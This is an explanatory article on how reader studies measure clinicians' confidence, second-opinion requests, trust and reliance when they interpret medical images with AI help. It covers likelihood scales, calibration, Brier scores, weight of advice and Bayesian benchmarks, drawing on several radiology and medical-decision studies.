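# Reader confidence and requests for second opinions as measures of trust in AI-assisted diagnosis

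## What confidence, trust and reliance mean in a reader study

Clinicians increasingly interpret medical images with help from artificial intelligence (AI). The software scores an X-ray, a tissue slide or a photograph of a mole for signs of disease, and a clinician decides how to use the score. The benefit depends on both the software's accuracy and the clinician's response to it. Clinicians who accept every suggestion will repeat the software's mistakes, and those who ignore every suggestion gain nothing from it. To find out how clinicians respond, researchers run reader studies, experiments in which several clinicians (the readers) interpret the same set of cases, usually with and without AI. Some of these studies also ask the readers how likely an abnormality is, or whether they would want a colleague to take a look. Researchers take the answers as signs of confidence, and can then easily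 take confidence as a sign of trust in the AI.

Suppose a radiologist is checking a chest X-ray for one finding, an abnormality she can mark as present or absent. The red triangle next to the finding's name is the AI flag, which appears whenever the AI's score for that finding passes a set threshold. She studies the image, moves a slider to 70%, marks the finding as present and ticks a box for a second opinion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, showed almost exactly this screen to 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays of dogs. The threshold was 60%, and the readers gave all three responses for each of 33 findings in every image.

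None of the reader's three answers is about the AI. The slider records her estimate, from 0% to 100%, of the probability that the patient has the finding. The mark for "present" records her call, which would go into a report and could later be proved right or wrong. For the tick, Fogliato and colleagues asked readers whether they would seek a colleague's opinion before the final call if they met the same patient in their daily work. No reader then consulted a colleague, so the tick records only what she says she would do.

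### Four terms that are easy to run together

Confidence is how sure the reader is that her own call is correct. According to Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, the leading theory is that confidence reflects the probability that the decision is right. On that theory, a slider likelihood of 70% with the call "present" implies 70% confidence, but a likelihood of 10% with the call "absent" implies 90%. In a visual task with three options, Li and Ma found instead that people's reported confidence followed the gap in probability between the best option and the next best. The two accounts are equivalent for a present-or-absent call, but not for a choice among three diagnoses. On Li and Ma's account, a reader would feel less sure with probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% than with 50%, 25% and 25%, even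 though her chance of being right is the same.

Trust has a different object, the AI. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. They report that the most widely used definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See place beliefs before attitudes, attitudes before intentions, and intentions before behaviour, though circumstances can interfere along the way. Willingness is therefore a step closer to action than an attitude is, but the difference rarely matters for a reader looking at an X-ray. Her trust is her willingness to depend on the AI when she cannot be certain, and she has or lacks it before she acts.

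Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish two ways to fail at this, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Researchers have several formulas for scoring appropriate reliance, all of which require data on whether the AI was right in each case.

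A reader's confidence, trust and reliance can differ on the same case. A reader who thinks highly of the AI might follow its flag on a blurred film with a score of 61% and still have little confidence in the diagnosis. Her colleague of thirty years' experience might be certain he sees a fracture and never look at the score. He doesn't rely on the AI at all, and his answers don't show whether he trusts it. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) found readers like him when they interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*. Many of the experienced ones felt they didn't need the AI's information to reach a decision, and one dermatologist would cut out a lesion that still looked wrong even if the AI rated it benign.

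Circumstances can make trust and reliance diverge. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a tired reader may think little of the AI and follow it anyway because checking takes effort. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that a person who finds the system trustworthy and a person who does not can make the same decision to rely on it, so their behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish them.

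A reader who accepts every flag relies on the AI completely. If the AI is right nine times out of ten, she will do well on average, but she will also accept the wrong flags. Even if her score is high, her reliance is not appropriate, because she treats good and bad advice alike.

### From a tick to a verdict

To get from the radiologist's slider and tick to a conclusion about how well she uses the AI, one has to make three inferences:

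1. From response to confidence. A likelihood near 0% or 100%, or an empty second-opinion box, means that the reader is sure of her call.
2. From confidence to trust. A reader who is surer of her calls when she has the AI trusts the AI.
3. From trust to appropriate reliance. A reader who trusts the AI follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

Every link has to hold, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

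A reader may ask for a second opinion because she doubts her diagnosis, but she may also ask because a miss would be disastrous, however sure she is. This makes it hard to infer her confidence from whether she asked.

A larger problem with inferring trust from confidence is that confidence has other sources. The radiologist's 70% may come entirely from the X-ray. Even when the AI does make readers more confident, they may not be depending on it. Many of the clinicians Partridge and colleagues interviewed made up their minds before looking at the AI's output, and felt reassured when it agreed. That reassurance may be a kind of trust, but they would have made the same call on those cases without the AI. It is also unclear whether high confidence suggests more trust or less. Lee and See list the operator's self-confidence among the factors other than trust that shape reliance, and a reader who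 is very sure of herself may feel she doesn't need the AI.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. (Confidence is also called calibrated when it matches the share of calls that prove correct.) If the AI is right in 90% of cases and a reader trusts it to exactly that degree, she still has to work out which cases make up the other 10% to rely on it appropriately. Lee and See address this with specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions and moments. A reader might trust the AI on fractures, for example, but doubt it on faint shadows in the lung. A general sense that the tool is good does not help her make that distinction. Raees and Papangelis go further and argue, from recent experiments, that researchers cannot learn about appropriate reliance from measures of trust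 at all.

### Why researchers use proxies

A proxy is something observable that researchers record in place of what they cannot observe directly. Trust is a clear candidate for measurement by proxy. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes trust as a latent construct, meaning one that cannot be measured directly, and adds that questionnaires are too intrusive for applied settings.

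Repeating a trust questionnaire throughout a reader study would be intrusive. One common questionnaire has 12 items, according to *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI) by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022). Each reader in the veterinary experiment judged 33 findings in each of 40 images, so the questionnaire would require 15,840 answers per reader if repeated after every finding, or 480 if repeated after every image. Fogliato and colleagues instead asked one question after each image, whether the AI had helped, and kept the longer questionnaire for the end. That is sensible, but a questionnaire at the end gives one impression of the whole session and cannot show on which images the reader relied on the AI. Self-reports also suffer from faulty recall and match actual reliance imperfectly, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*.

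In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) sort the known methods into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Physiological measures such as eye movements, heart rate and brain activity can follow a reader from moment to moment, but they usually need special equipment. Behaviour is easier to record and is what researchers need to study reliance, but labelling it trust is risky. Scharowski and colleagues compare an experiment that counted how often people went along with a machine's prediction with another that gave people a survey scale. Both sets of researchers called the result trust. Using the same word for both can lead researchers to infer reliance from survey answers alone, or trust from behaviour alone, and either inference may be wrong.

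The slider and the tick are appealing because they take seconds and give an answer for every finding, and Fogliato and colleagues modelled them on judgements that radiologists already make in their jobs. But they are an odd fit for Kohn and colleagues' scheme, because both are self-reports, one about the patient and the other about a colleague the reader might consult. Fogliato and colleagues call the share of second opinions "a proxy for confidence", but they also use the requests to make a claim about how readers used the AI. From the cases in which readers wanted a second opinion, they suggest that those who saw the AI's output from the start may have weighed it more carefully.

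### How a reader study is built

*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images. It describes the usual design of a reader study, in which several readers interpret many cases under more than one condition, typically with and without the AI. In the fully crossed version, every reader reads every case, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

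The cases in a reader study rarely match those seen on an ordinary working day. Many abnormalities are rare, so a study of consecutive patients might have to be very large. The FDA therefore accepts case sets enriched with abnormal or difficult cases, but warns that enrichment is likely to change how readers perform. *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* used 130 deliberately hard cases, 40 clearer positive cases and 80 negative cases. Readers have more reason for doubt with such a set than on a normal shift, so their average confidence, or how often they want a colleague's opinion, should not be assumed to be the same in the clinic.

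Researchers then need a reference standard, or "ground truth", to check the answers against. Sometimes the standard is solid. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used pathology for the cancers and two years of normal follow-up for everyone else. Often the standard is the opinion of other readers. For the dog X-rays, 10 to 13 radiologists had labelled each image independently, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had identified it. "The AI was wrong" then means that the AI's output differed from the radiologists' combined label. That is weaker evidence of an error than pathology or follow-up would give, and it is weakest in the cases where a reader would most naturally want a second opinion.

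The FDA suggests that readers might first make a yes-or-no call and then immediately give a rating consistent with it, on a scale of, for example, 7 or 100 points. It wants researchers to calculate sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases that readers catch) and specificity (the share of normal cases that they clear) from the explicit call, rather than infer the call from the rating by, for example, treating 60% as a yes.

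Researchers measure what the AI changes by comparing aided with unaided readings. A reader who sees the same image twice may remember it, so researchers leave a gap between sessions, called a washout period. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, four readers worked without AI, waited six weeks, and read the same images with it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* put the aided session first and left a gap of at least two weeks. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found gaps from one week to six months, and four studies with no gap. In those four, readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answer.

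That last arrangement is a two-step workflow, in which the reader records a provisional call before the AI's output appears. In a one-step workflow, the output is on the screen with the case from the start. Fogliato and colleagues ran their experiment to compare the two. The choice strongly affects how reliance can be measured. The two-step workflow records the reader's judgment of every finding before and after the AI's output, so a change of mind is visible. With one step, a reader who agrees with the AI's flag may have followed it or may have seen the same thing herself, and only a separate unaided reading can help to decide which. The drawback of the two-step workflow is that readers are sometimes reluctant to take back an answer they have just committed to.

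A study of reliance, unlike a study of accuracy, also needs the AI to be wrong often enough for readers to have something to overrule. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gave nine readers a set with ten false-positive cases. Before the first session, the researchers showed them five examples in which the AI was right, partly to "cultivate trust", so to some extent the researchers created the trust in that study. In the eye-tracking study, the researchers drew the marks by hand to reach 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the readers that they were AI output. The FDA, which is concerned with estimating a product's benefit fairly, advises against choosing cases by how the software performs on them, but a study of appropriate reliance may have to choose them that way.

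### Two meanings of "second opinion"

The radiologist who ticked the box for a second opinion wanted another person to look at the X-ray, but much of the literature also calls the AI a second opinion. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, describes AI as an "independent second opinion" or safety net that flags regions the radiologist may have overlooked. Some clinicians interviewed by Partridge and colleagues turned to the AI when they could not settle a case, and likened this to asking a colleague. They disagreed about how good a colleague it was. One compared it to having another person in the room, and another compared it to a less expert colleague.

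In many breast screening programmes, two people routinely read every mammogram. The screening study mentioned above simulated such a programme, with the AI replacing the first reader. The protocol requires the second reading, so it is not a sign of doubt.

The second-opinion rate is the share of readings in which the reader asks for a colleague's view or says that she would. Counting consultation of the AI as a second opinion too would be misleading, because the two can move in opposite directions. If a hospital installs an AI and its radiologists start to consult each other less, they may be relying on the AI in place of a colleague. Or they may have looked at its output, thought little of it, and become surer of their own judgement. The second-opinion rate would be the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

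## Likelihood estimates as a measure of confidence

The radiologist's slider comes from scales on which readers rate how likely disease is. Researchers use these ratings to measure how well readers can tell sick patients from healthy ones, not how confident readers feel in their own judgment.

### Ratings and the ROC curve

Ratings give a series of sensitivities and specificities for a reader, rather than the single pair that yes-or-no calls give, because the researcher can decide afterwards how high a rating has to be to count as a yes. *Predictive value of ultrasound BIRADS in conjunction with cytological and histopathological outcomes* (2025) did this for breast ultrasound in 160 patients, using BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast lesion looks. Counting only the top grade as a yes detected 68.8% of the cancers, with false alarms in 6.2% of the benign cases.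 Lowering the cut-off by one grade raised these figures to 85.9% and 15.6%, and lowering it by two more raised them to 98.4% and 59.4%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a diseased case gets a higher rating than a healthy one, as *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* explains. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

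The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the ratings. A reader who gave every diseased case 3% and every healthy case 2% would score a perfect 1, even though she had rated every patient as almost certainly healthy. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) makes the same point about computer models. A model with a good area of 0.85 can still give a 70% probability of diabetes to a group in which only 30% have it.

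Researchers often call likelihood ratings "confidence scores", but a low score can mean high confidence, because a reader who is sure of the diagnosis can be at either end of the scale. *Image Registration Improves Confidence and Accuracy of Image Interpretation* gave six neuroradiologists a scale from 1 to 20, on which 1 meant absolute confidence that a tumour had not progressed, 20 meant absolute confidence that it had, and 10 meant even odds. In *Deep learning approach for discrimination of liver lesions using nine time-phase images*, five liver specialists recorded their "confidence" by clicking on a bar that ran from definitely benign to definitely malignant.

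### From likelihood to confidence

Taking the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* converts a likelihood *p* into confidence, so estimates of 90% and 10% both become 90% confidence. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, applied this rule to 314,400 estimates from 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI. Distance from 50% carries the same information, and is 40 points for estimates of both 90% and 10%.

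Each likelihood has to be converted to a confidence before any averaging. Suppose one reader gives 10% and 90% for two findings, and another gives 50% for both. Each has an average likelihood of 50%, but the first reader's average confidence is 90% and the second's is 50%. For the same reason, a rise in average likelihood does not mean that readers have become more confident. A reader who moves from 40% to 10% lowers her likelihood but raises her confidence from 60% to 90%.

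A confidence rating can also be converted into a likelihood estimate if the yes-or-no answer is known. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) did this to produce a ROC curve for language models that had answered yes or no and given a confidence. The researchers kept the confidence when the answer was yes and subtracted it from 1 when the answer was no. Without the answer, a confidence of 90% could have meant a likelihood of 90% or 10%.

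Martin's rule assumes that a reader calls a finding present whenever she thinks it more likely than not, but she often has good reason to do otherwise. Suppose she thinks a shadow has a 40% chance of being cancer, and that missing a cancer is four times as bad as raising a false alarm. The expected harm is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units if she calls it absent and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units if she calls it present. Calling it present does less expected harm as long as her estimate is above 20%. She may therefore have no doubt about what to do, even though she thinks her call is probably wrong. Martin's rule would treat her estimate as a call of "absent" with 60% confidence, although she called the cancer present.

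Real preferences can be far more lopsided than four to one. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that women in breast screening would accept 500 false positives for one additional cancer found. A reader who applied that ratio would recall a woman whenever her probability of cancer was above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

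If the study recorded the call separately, a simple fix is to use *p* when the reader said "present" and 1 − *p* when she said "absent". For the shadow this gives 40%, which is how sure she is that her call is correct, but not how sure she is of the decision. The study design of Fogliato and colleagues allows this calculation.

### Asking about confidence directly

A researcher could skip the arithmetic and ask readers "How confident are you?" on a scale from 1 to 10. *A Deep Learning Image Reconstruction Algorithm for Improving Image Quality* used a five-point scale, from very poor confidence ("with no certainty") to excellent confidence ("with full certainty").

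Asking a clinician directly how confident she is can show how much she trusts her own probability estimate, which the slider can't record. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* distinguishes a clinician's degree of belief in the diagnosis, which is a first-order probability, from her degree of belief in that probability, which is a second-order one. The second is partly a judgement of whether she knows enough. For example, a radiologist might put the chance of malignancy at 50% for a nodule on a sharp image, because about half of all nodules like it are malignant, and also at 50% for a smudge on a blurred film, because she can't make it out. She could defend the first estimate, while a better film might move the second to 5% or 95%. If someone asked how confident she was, she might answer 8 for the nodule and 2 for the smudge, and that difference would matter for predicting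 whether she'd look for more information.

If a reader rates her confidence as 8 out of 10, researchers cannot tell from the rating whether she thinks the disease is present. The rating is also not a probability, so they cannot check it against the share of her calls that prove correct. It is also unclear what she is rating. Mallett and colleagues cite work by Harrington, who asked radiologists to define "high confidence" and collected ten different interpretations. Some took it to mean that the image quality was good, others that the finding was obvious or familiar, and others that they were confident in their own judgement. An AI that sharpened the image could raise confidence in the first sense without making anyone surer of the diagnosis.

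The slider is therefore better for checking confidence against the truth. Researchers who wanted to know how firmly readers held their estimates would have to ask them that as well.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To check calibration, a researcher converts each likelihood into confidence, sorts the calls into groups by stated confidence, and works out the share of correct calls in each group. The table shows the results for 100 calls by an imaginary reader.

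| Stated confidence | Calls | Correct calls | Actual accuracy | Stated minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | −5 points |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 15 | 75% | +5 points |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | +10 points |

She is slightly underconfident when she feels unsure and overconfident when she feels sure. Her average confidence is 78% and her overall accuracy is 74%, a gap of 4 points. This gap understates her miscalibration because the −5 in the first row cancels part of the overconfidence in the rows below. The average absolute gap, weighted by the number of calls in each row, is 6 points.

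The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the finding was present and 0 if it was absent. A likelihood of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the finding is present and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is absent. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, which *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an aviation experiment, treats as chance performance. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Brier proposed the score in 1950 for weather forecasts, and it is a "proper" scoring rule. A reader therefore gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes, without exaggerating or hedging.

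The imaginary reader's Brier score is 0.194. If she had stated her true accuracy in every row (65%, 70%, 75% and 80%), it would still have been 0.189. Only 0.005 of her score therefore comes from misjudging how often she is wrong, and the rest comes from being wrong that often. The Brier score mixes discrimination with calibration, so AI can improve a reader's score just by helping her make better calls. The score also ignores how much harm an error does. A miss at 10% and a false alarm at 90% both add 0.81, even if one is much worse for the patient.

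Martin's results suggest that calibration is related to how much radiologists benefit from AI, but the evidence depends on the method of analysis. The radiologists' average accuracy, measured as agreement with a panel of five experts, was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Martin measured calibration by the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose gap was smaller by one standard deviation (a typical difference between radiologists) gained about half a percentage point more from the AI, which is as large as the average gain. But calibration did not predict the gain when Martin left accuracy out of the analysis. With a different measure, which sorted the likelihoods into ten groups and compared them with how often the finding was present, the association was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

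### Do physicians know when they are right?

*Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known test of physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, though it involved neither images nor AI. Friedman and colleagues recruited 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists. They wrote two- to four-page summaries of 36 difficult cases with a definitive diagnosis and gave each participant nine. The participants listed the diagnoses they were considering, and the researchers counted a list as correct if the true diagnosis was anywhere on it.

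Friedman and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to seek assistance at that point, rather than how likely they were to be right, and took reluctance to seek it as confidence. The scale had four points, according to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005). They then compared confidence with correctness using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.314 overall, 0.349 for students, 0.227 for residents and 0.285 for faculty.

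Experience made the physicians more accurate but did little to improve how well their confidence matched their correctness. Today's Hospitalist reports that 40% of answers were correct overall, with 44% correct for residents and 50% for faculty. Confidence matched correctness in 63% of the residents' cases and 64% of the faculty's, but in 78% of the students'. Friedman attributed the students' higher figure to their knowing that the cases were too hard for them. The overall and group figures imply that students were right only about a quarter of the time, so a student who asked for help with every case would have scored a match in about three-quarters of them.

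When confidence and correctness disagreed, residents were overconfident in 41% of cases, faculty in 36% and students in 25%. These were about 15%, 13% and 6% of all cases. All three groups more often made the opposite mistake of wanting help with a diagnosis that was already right.

Some of that apparent underconfidence may come from what the physicians were asked. A careful internist who is 90% sure may still look things up, and Friedman and colleagues would have counted her as doubtful. The cases were also unusually hard, and often lacked the test result that would have settled the diagnosis. The experiment is good evidence that physicians' sense of needing help is a poor guide to whether they need it, but weaker evidence about calibration in the strict sense, because the physicians never stated probabilities.

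In other experiments, participants did report their confidence, and it hardly changed when their accuracy did. In one, doctors were nearly as confident about complex cases as about simple ones, according to Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*. In another, *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students diagnosed skin lesions more accurately after structured reflection, but their calibration did not improve, mainly because their confidence barely changed. A tool that makes readers more accurate might likewise leave their stated confidence unchanged.

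### Faults of sliders and rating scales

In the veterinary experiment, the likelihood slider started at 0% and about three quarters of the answers stayed there. The data don't show which readers were certain and which didn't bother to move the slider. Converting likelihood into confidence makes this worse, because an untouched 0% becomes 100% confidence that the finding is absent. Since only about 7% of the findings were present, a reader who never moved a slider would have been right 93% of the time and had an excellent Brier score of 0.07.

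Mallett and colleagues had a similar problem even without a default. Ten radiologists looked for polyps in colon scans of 107 patients, with and without software that marked suspicious spots. They were supposed to give a score of 25 to 100 to anything they were confident was a polyp, and 1 to 24 to anything that was probably something else. In practice they scored little besides polyps, because a normal colon has too many harmless irregularities to rate them all. The statisticians entered a zero wherever a score was missing, and zero became the most common score for every radiologist. Depending on the radiologist, only 15% to 47% of the patients contributed to the shape of the ROC curve.

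The radiologists also used the scale differently, despite identical instructions. Scores rose with the size of the polyp, so some readers may have been rating how big or obvious it was. Such differences in scoring can change the result. When Mallett and colleagues changed one reader's scores for two healthy patients from 40 and 50 to 70, the area under the fitted curve rose from 0.84 to 0.96, although greater suspicion of healthy patients should worsen a reader's result. For three of the five readers they examined closely, the software raised sensitivity by 13 to 22 percentage points, but the area under the curve fell. Defenders of ROC analysis reply that these readers merely lowered their threshold for calling a patient positive, which also produces more false alarms. Mallett and colleagues answer that a changed threshold still affects what happens to patients.

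Comparing each reader's estimates with and without the AI removes some of these differences, but only if the reader uses the scale the same way both times, and Harrington found no evidence that radiologists do.

Many readers barely use the middle of the scale. Mallett and colleagues cite Gur's review of several of his own studies of well-defined abnormalities. With few exceptions, more than 90% of the ratings in those studies were above 89% or below 11%. Such ratings add little to a yes-or-no call, and an AI can hardly raise confidence that is already near its limit. Some researchers have suggested training readers to spread their ratings out. Gur objected that the results might then no longer apply to ordinary clinical work. His objection seems right, because ratings from readers who were taught to sound less certain can't be treated as a measure of how certain they are.

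Coarse scales lose information too. The veterinary slider moved in steps of 10%, so a reader who believed 95% had to round to 90% or 100%, an error as large as two of the gaps in the calibration table. At the bottom of the scale, 0.2% and 4% both round to 0%, though in cancer screening the difference could determine whether a patient comes back for more tests. On scales with only a few points, the same number can mean different things. In *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography*, readers rated the same patients on a five-point and a seven-point scale, and a score of 4 counted as positive on both, although it is the second-highest score on the first scale and the middle score on the second.

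An average can also mislead when it covers only the findings that readers called present. Fogliato and colleagues restricted their analysis of likelihoods to these findings to get around the untouched sliders. Suppose one reader gives likelihoods of 90%, 80% and 40% for three findings and calls the first two present, for an average of 85% over those two. A second reader gives 95%, 85% and 60% and calls all three present, for an average of 80%. The second reader gave a higher likelihood for every finding, yet her average is lower because it includes a borderline case that the first reader's average leaves out. If all three estimates are converted into confidence in the reader's call, so that a 40% likelihood for a finding called absent becomes 60% confidence, the averages are 77% for the first reader and 80% for the second. But that calculation needs genuine answers for the absent findings,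 where readers are most likely to have left the slider alone.

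## How likelihood and confidence change after the AI's advice

To measure how far the AI influenced a reader, researchers need her estimates of the same finding with and without the AI. The shift between the two is an appealing measure of trust, because a reader would be expected to move towards the AI's estimate only if she is willing to depend on it.

### Weight of advice

The size of the shift means little without the size of the disagreement. A reader who moves 20 points towards an AI that was 20 points away has adopted its estimate, while one who moves 20 points towards an AI that was 60 points away has gone a third of the way. Weight of advice allows for this by dividing the reader's move by the original gap:

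weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of pneumonia, sees the AI's estimate of 80%, and moves her slider to 50%. Her weight of advice is (50 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she kept her original estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. A negative weight means she moved away from the AI's estimate, and a weight above 1 means she moved past it.

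The formula works badly when the reader and the AI nearly agree. If the AI gives 72% and she moves from 70% to 75%, her weight of advice is 2.5, although she has hardly moved. A few such cases can dominate an average. If the AI gives exactly her own 70%, the formula divides by zero and can't score her response, even if seeing the AI agree raises her estimate to 85%. This is a serious gap, because many of the clinicians Partridge and colleagues interviewed felt reassured when the AI agreed with them.

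The AI also has to give a probability. If the radiologist sees only a red triangle that appears at any score above 60%, the researcher might enter the advice as 100%, even though the triangle doesn't mean the finding is certain. The radiologist's move from 30% to 50% then has a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.4.

Finally, readers change their minds without any advice. If the radiologist would have given 40% on a second look without the AI, the AI accounts for only 10 points of her 20-point shift. Measuring how much of the shift would have happened anyway requires a second reading without the AI, by her or by comparable readers.

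### How far should the reader have moved?

Weight of advice measures how far the reader moved, but to judge whether she moved the right amount, we also need to know how strong the AI's evidence was. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives this output when the finding is present than when it is absent. If the AI flags 60% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. Under Bayes' theorem, we multiply the reader's initial odds by this ratio to get the odds she should hold after seeing the flag. Her initial estimate of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which become 18 to 7, or 72%. By this standard, her move to 50% was much too small.

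That calculation assumes that, among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it, the AI's output is independent of her own impression. This is unlikely when both are working from the same X-ray. A hazy patch that made her suspicious may also have triggered the flag, in which case the flag partly repeats evidence she has already counted. Suppose that among patients whose films look to her just like this one, the AI flags 80% of those with pneumonia and 40% of those without. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so her odds should go from 3:7 to 6:7 and her estimate should be 46%, slightly below the 50% she moved to.

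| Relation between the flag and what the reader saw | Likelihood ratio | Correct estimate | Weight of advice at the correct estimate | The move to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | 72% | 0.84 | Much too small |
| Overlapping | 2 | 46% | 0.32 | Slightly too large |

A weight of 0.4 can therefore come from a reader who trusts the AI too little or from one who trusts it a little too much, and it is impossible to tell which from the weight alone.

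The right weight also depends on the reader's starting estimate. Suppose she sees the same independent flag, with its ratio of 6, but starts at 70%. Her odds rise from 7:3 to 14:1, so she should end at 93%. If the AI gave 80%, she should go well past it, for a weight of 2.3. Such a large weight can look like an overreaction, but it is correct here because two independent sources that both point to pneumonia are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

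How much evidence an AI score of 80% provides depends on how common the finding is. If the AI is well calibrated and 40% of patients have the finding, a score of 80% raises the odds from 2:3 to 4:1, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. If only 7% have it, the same score implies a likelihood ratio of about 53. A reader who responds identically in both cases gives the scores the same weight of advice, but at least one of those responses is wrong.

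### Measuring radiologists against the benchmark

This benchmark is hard to apply to real readers because researchers can't directly observe how much a radiologist's evidence overlaps with the AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate this overlap for chest X-rays. They first issued the paper in July 2023, and its current figures come from an August 2026 revision.

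They recruited 227 radiologists, the same number as in Martin's analysis of calibration, and drew on the records of 324 patients. Every radiologist always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether she also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They used three designs, because each way of comparing aided with unaided readings has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. Memory could not affect their answers, but nobody's aided and unaided readings of one patient could be compared.
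- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. They could not remember an AI score that they had not yet seen, but any effect of the AI was mixed with the effect of a second look.

The Vietnamese readings could be used to check the washout period. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's score when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

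The radiologists gave each probability on a continuous slider divided into six labelled ranges, such as "unlikely" for 30% to 50% and "likely" for 70% to 90%. They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up for any finding they had not ruled out. Some could win a $120 bonus, and their chance of winning fell as their average squared error, which the Brier score measures, rose. Honest estimates therefore gave them the best chance of winning. The bonus made no significant difference to the results.

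Before starting, the radiologists learned how the AI was built and how it had performed, and saw its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice.

The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI distinguished patients with these findings from those without them better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. Seeing the AI's scores reduced the average distance between radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%. If no radiologist moved past the AI's estimate, this corresponds to an average weight of advice of about 0.18, with larger disagreements counting for more.

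But the AI's advice did not bring the radiologists' estimates closer, on average, to the reference standard, which was the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The clinical history cut the average error by 4.0%. The AI improved the radiologists' estimates when it was confident that a finding was absent, and made them worse when its score was in the uncertain middle range. It also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and worsened the estimates of those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, with more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining it wrongly.

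To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' theorem with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(the reader's own odds)

Logarithms turn the multiplication of odds into addition. In the resulting sum, *b* is the weight a reader gives the AI and *d* is the weight she gives her own judgment. A perfect reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect when *b* is smaller. The data could come only from radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI.

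The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own evidence close to full weight. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the radiologists allowed for overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. They fitted one version of the model with the likelihood ratio corrected for overlap and another with the ratio for an independent AI. The version that ignored overlap fitted much better. The radiologists treated the AI's score as if it came from separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray.

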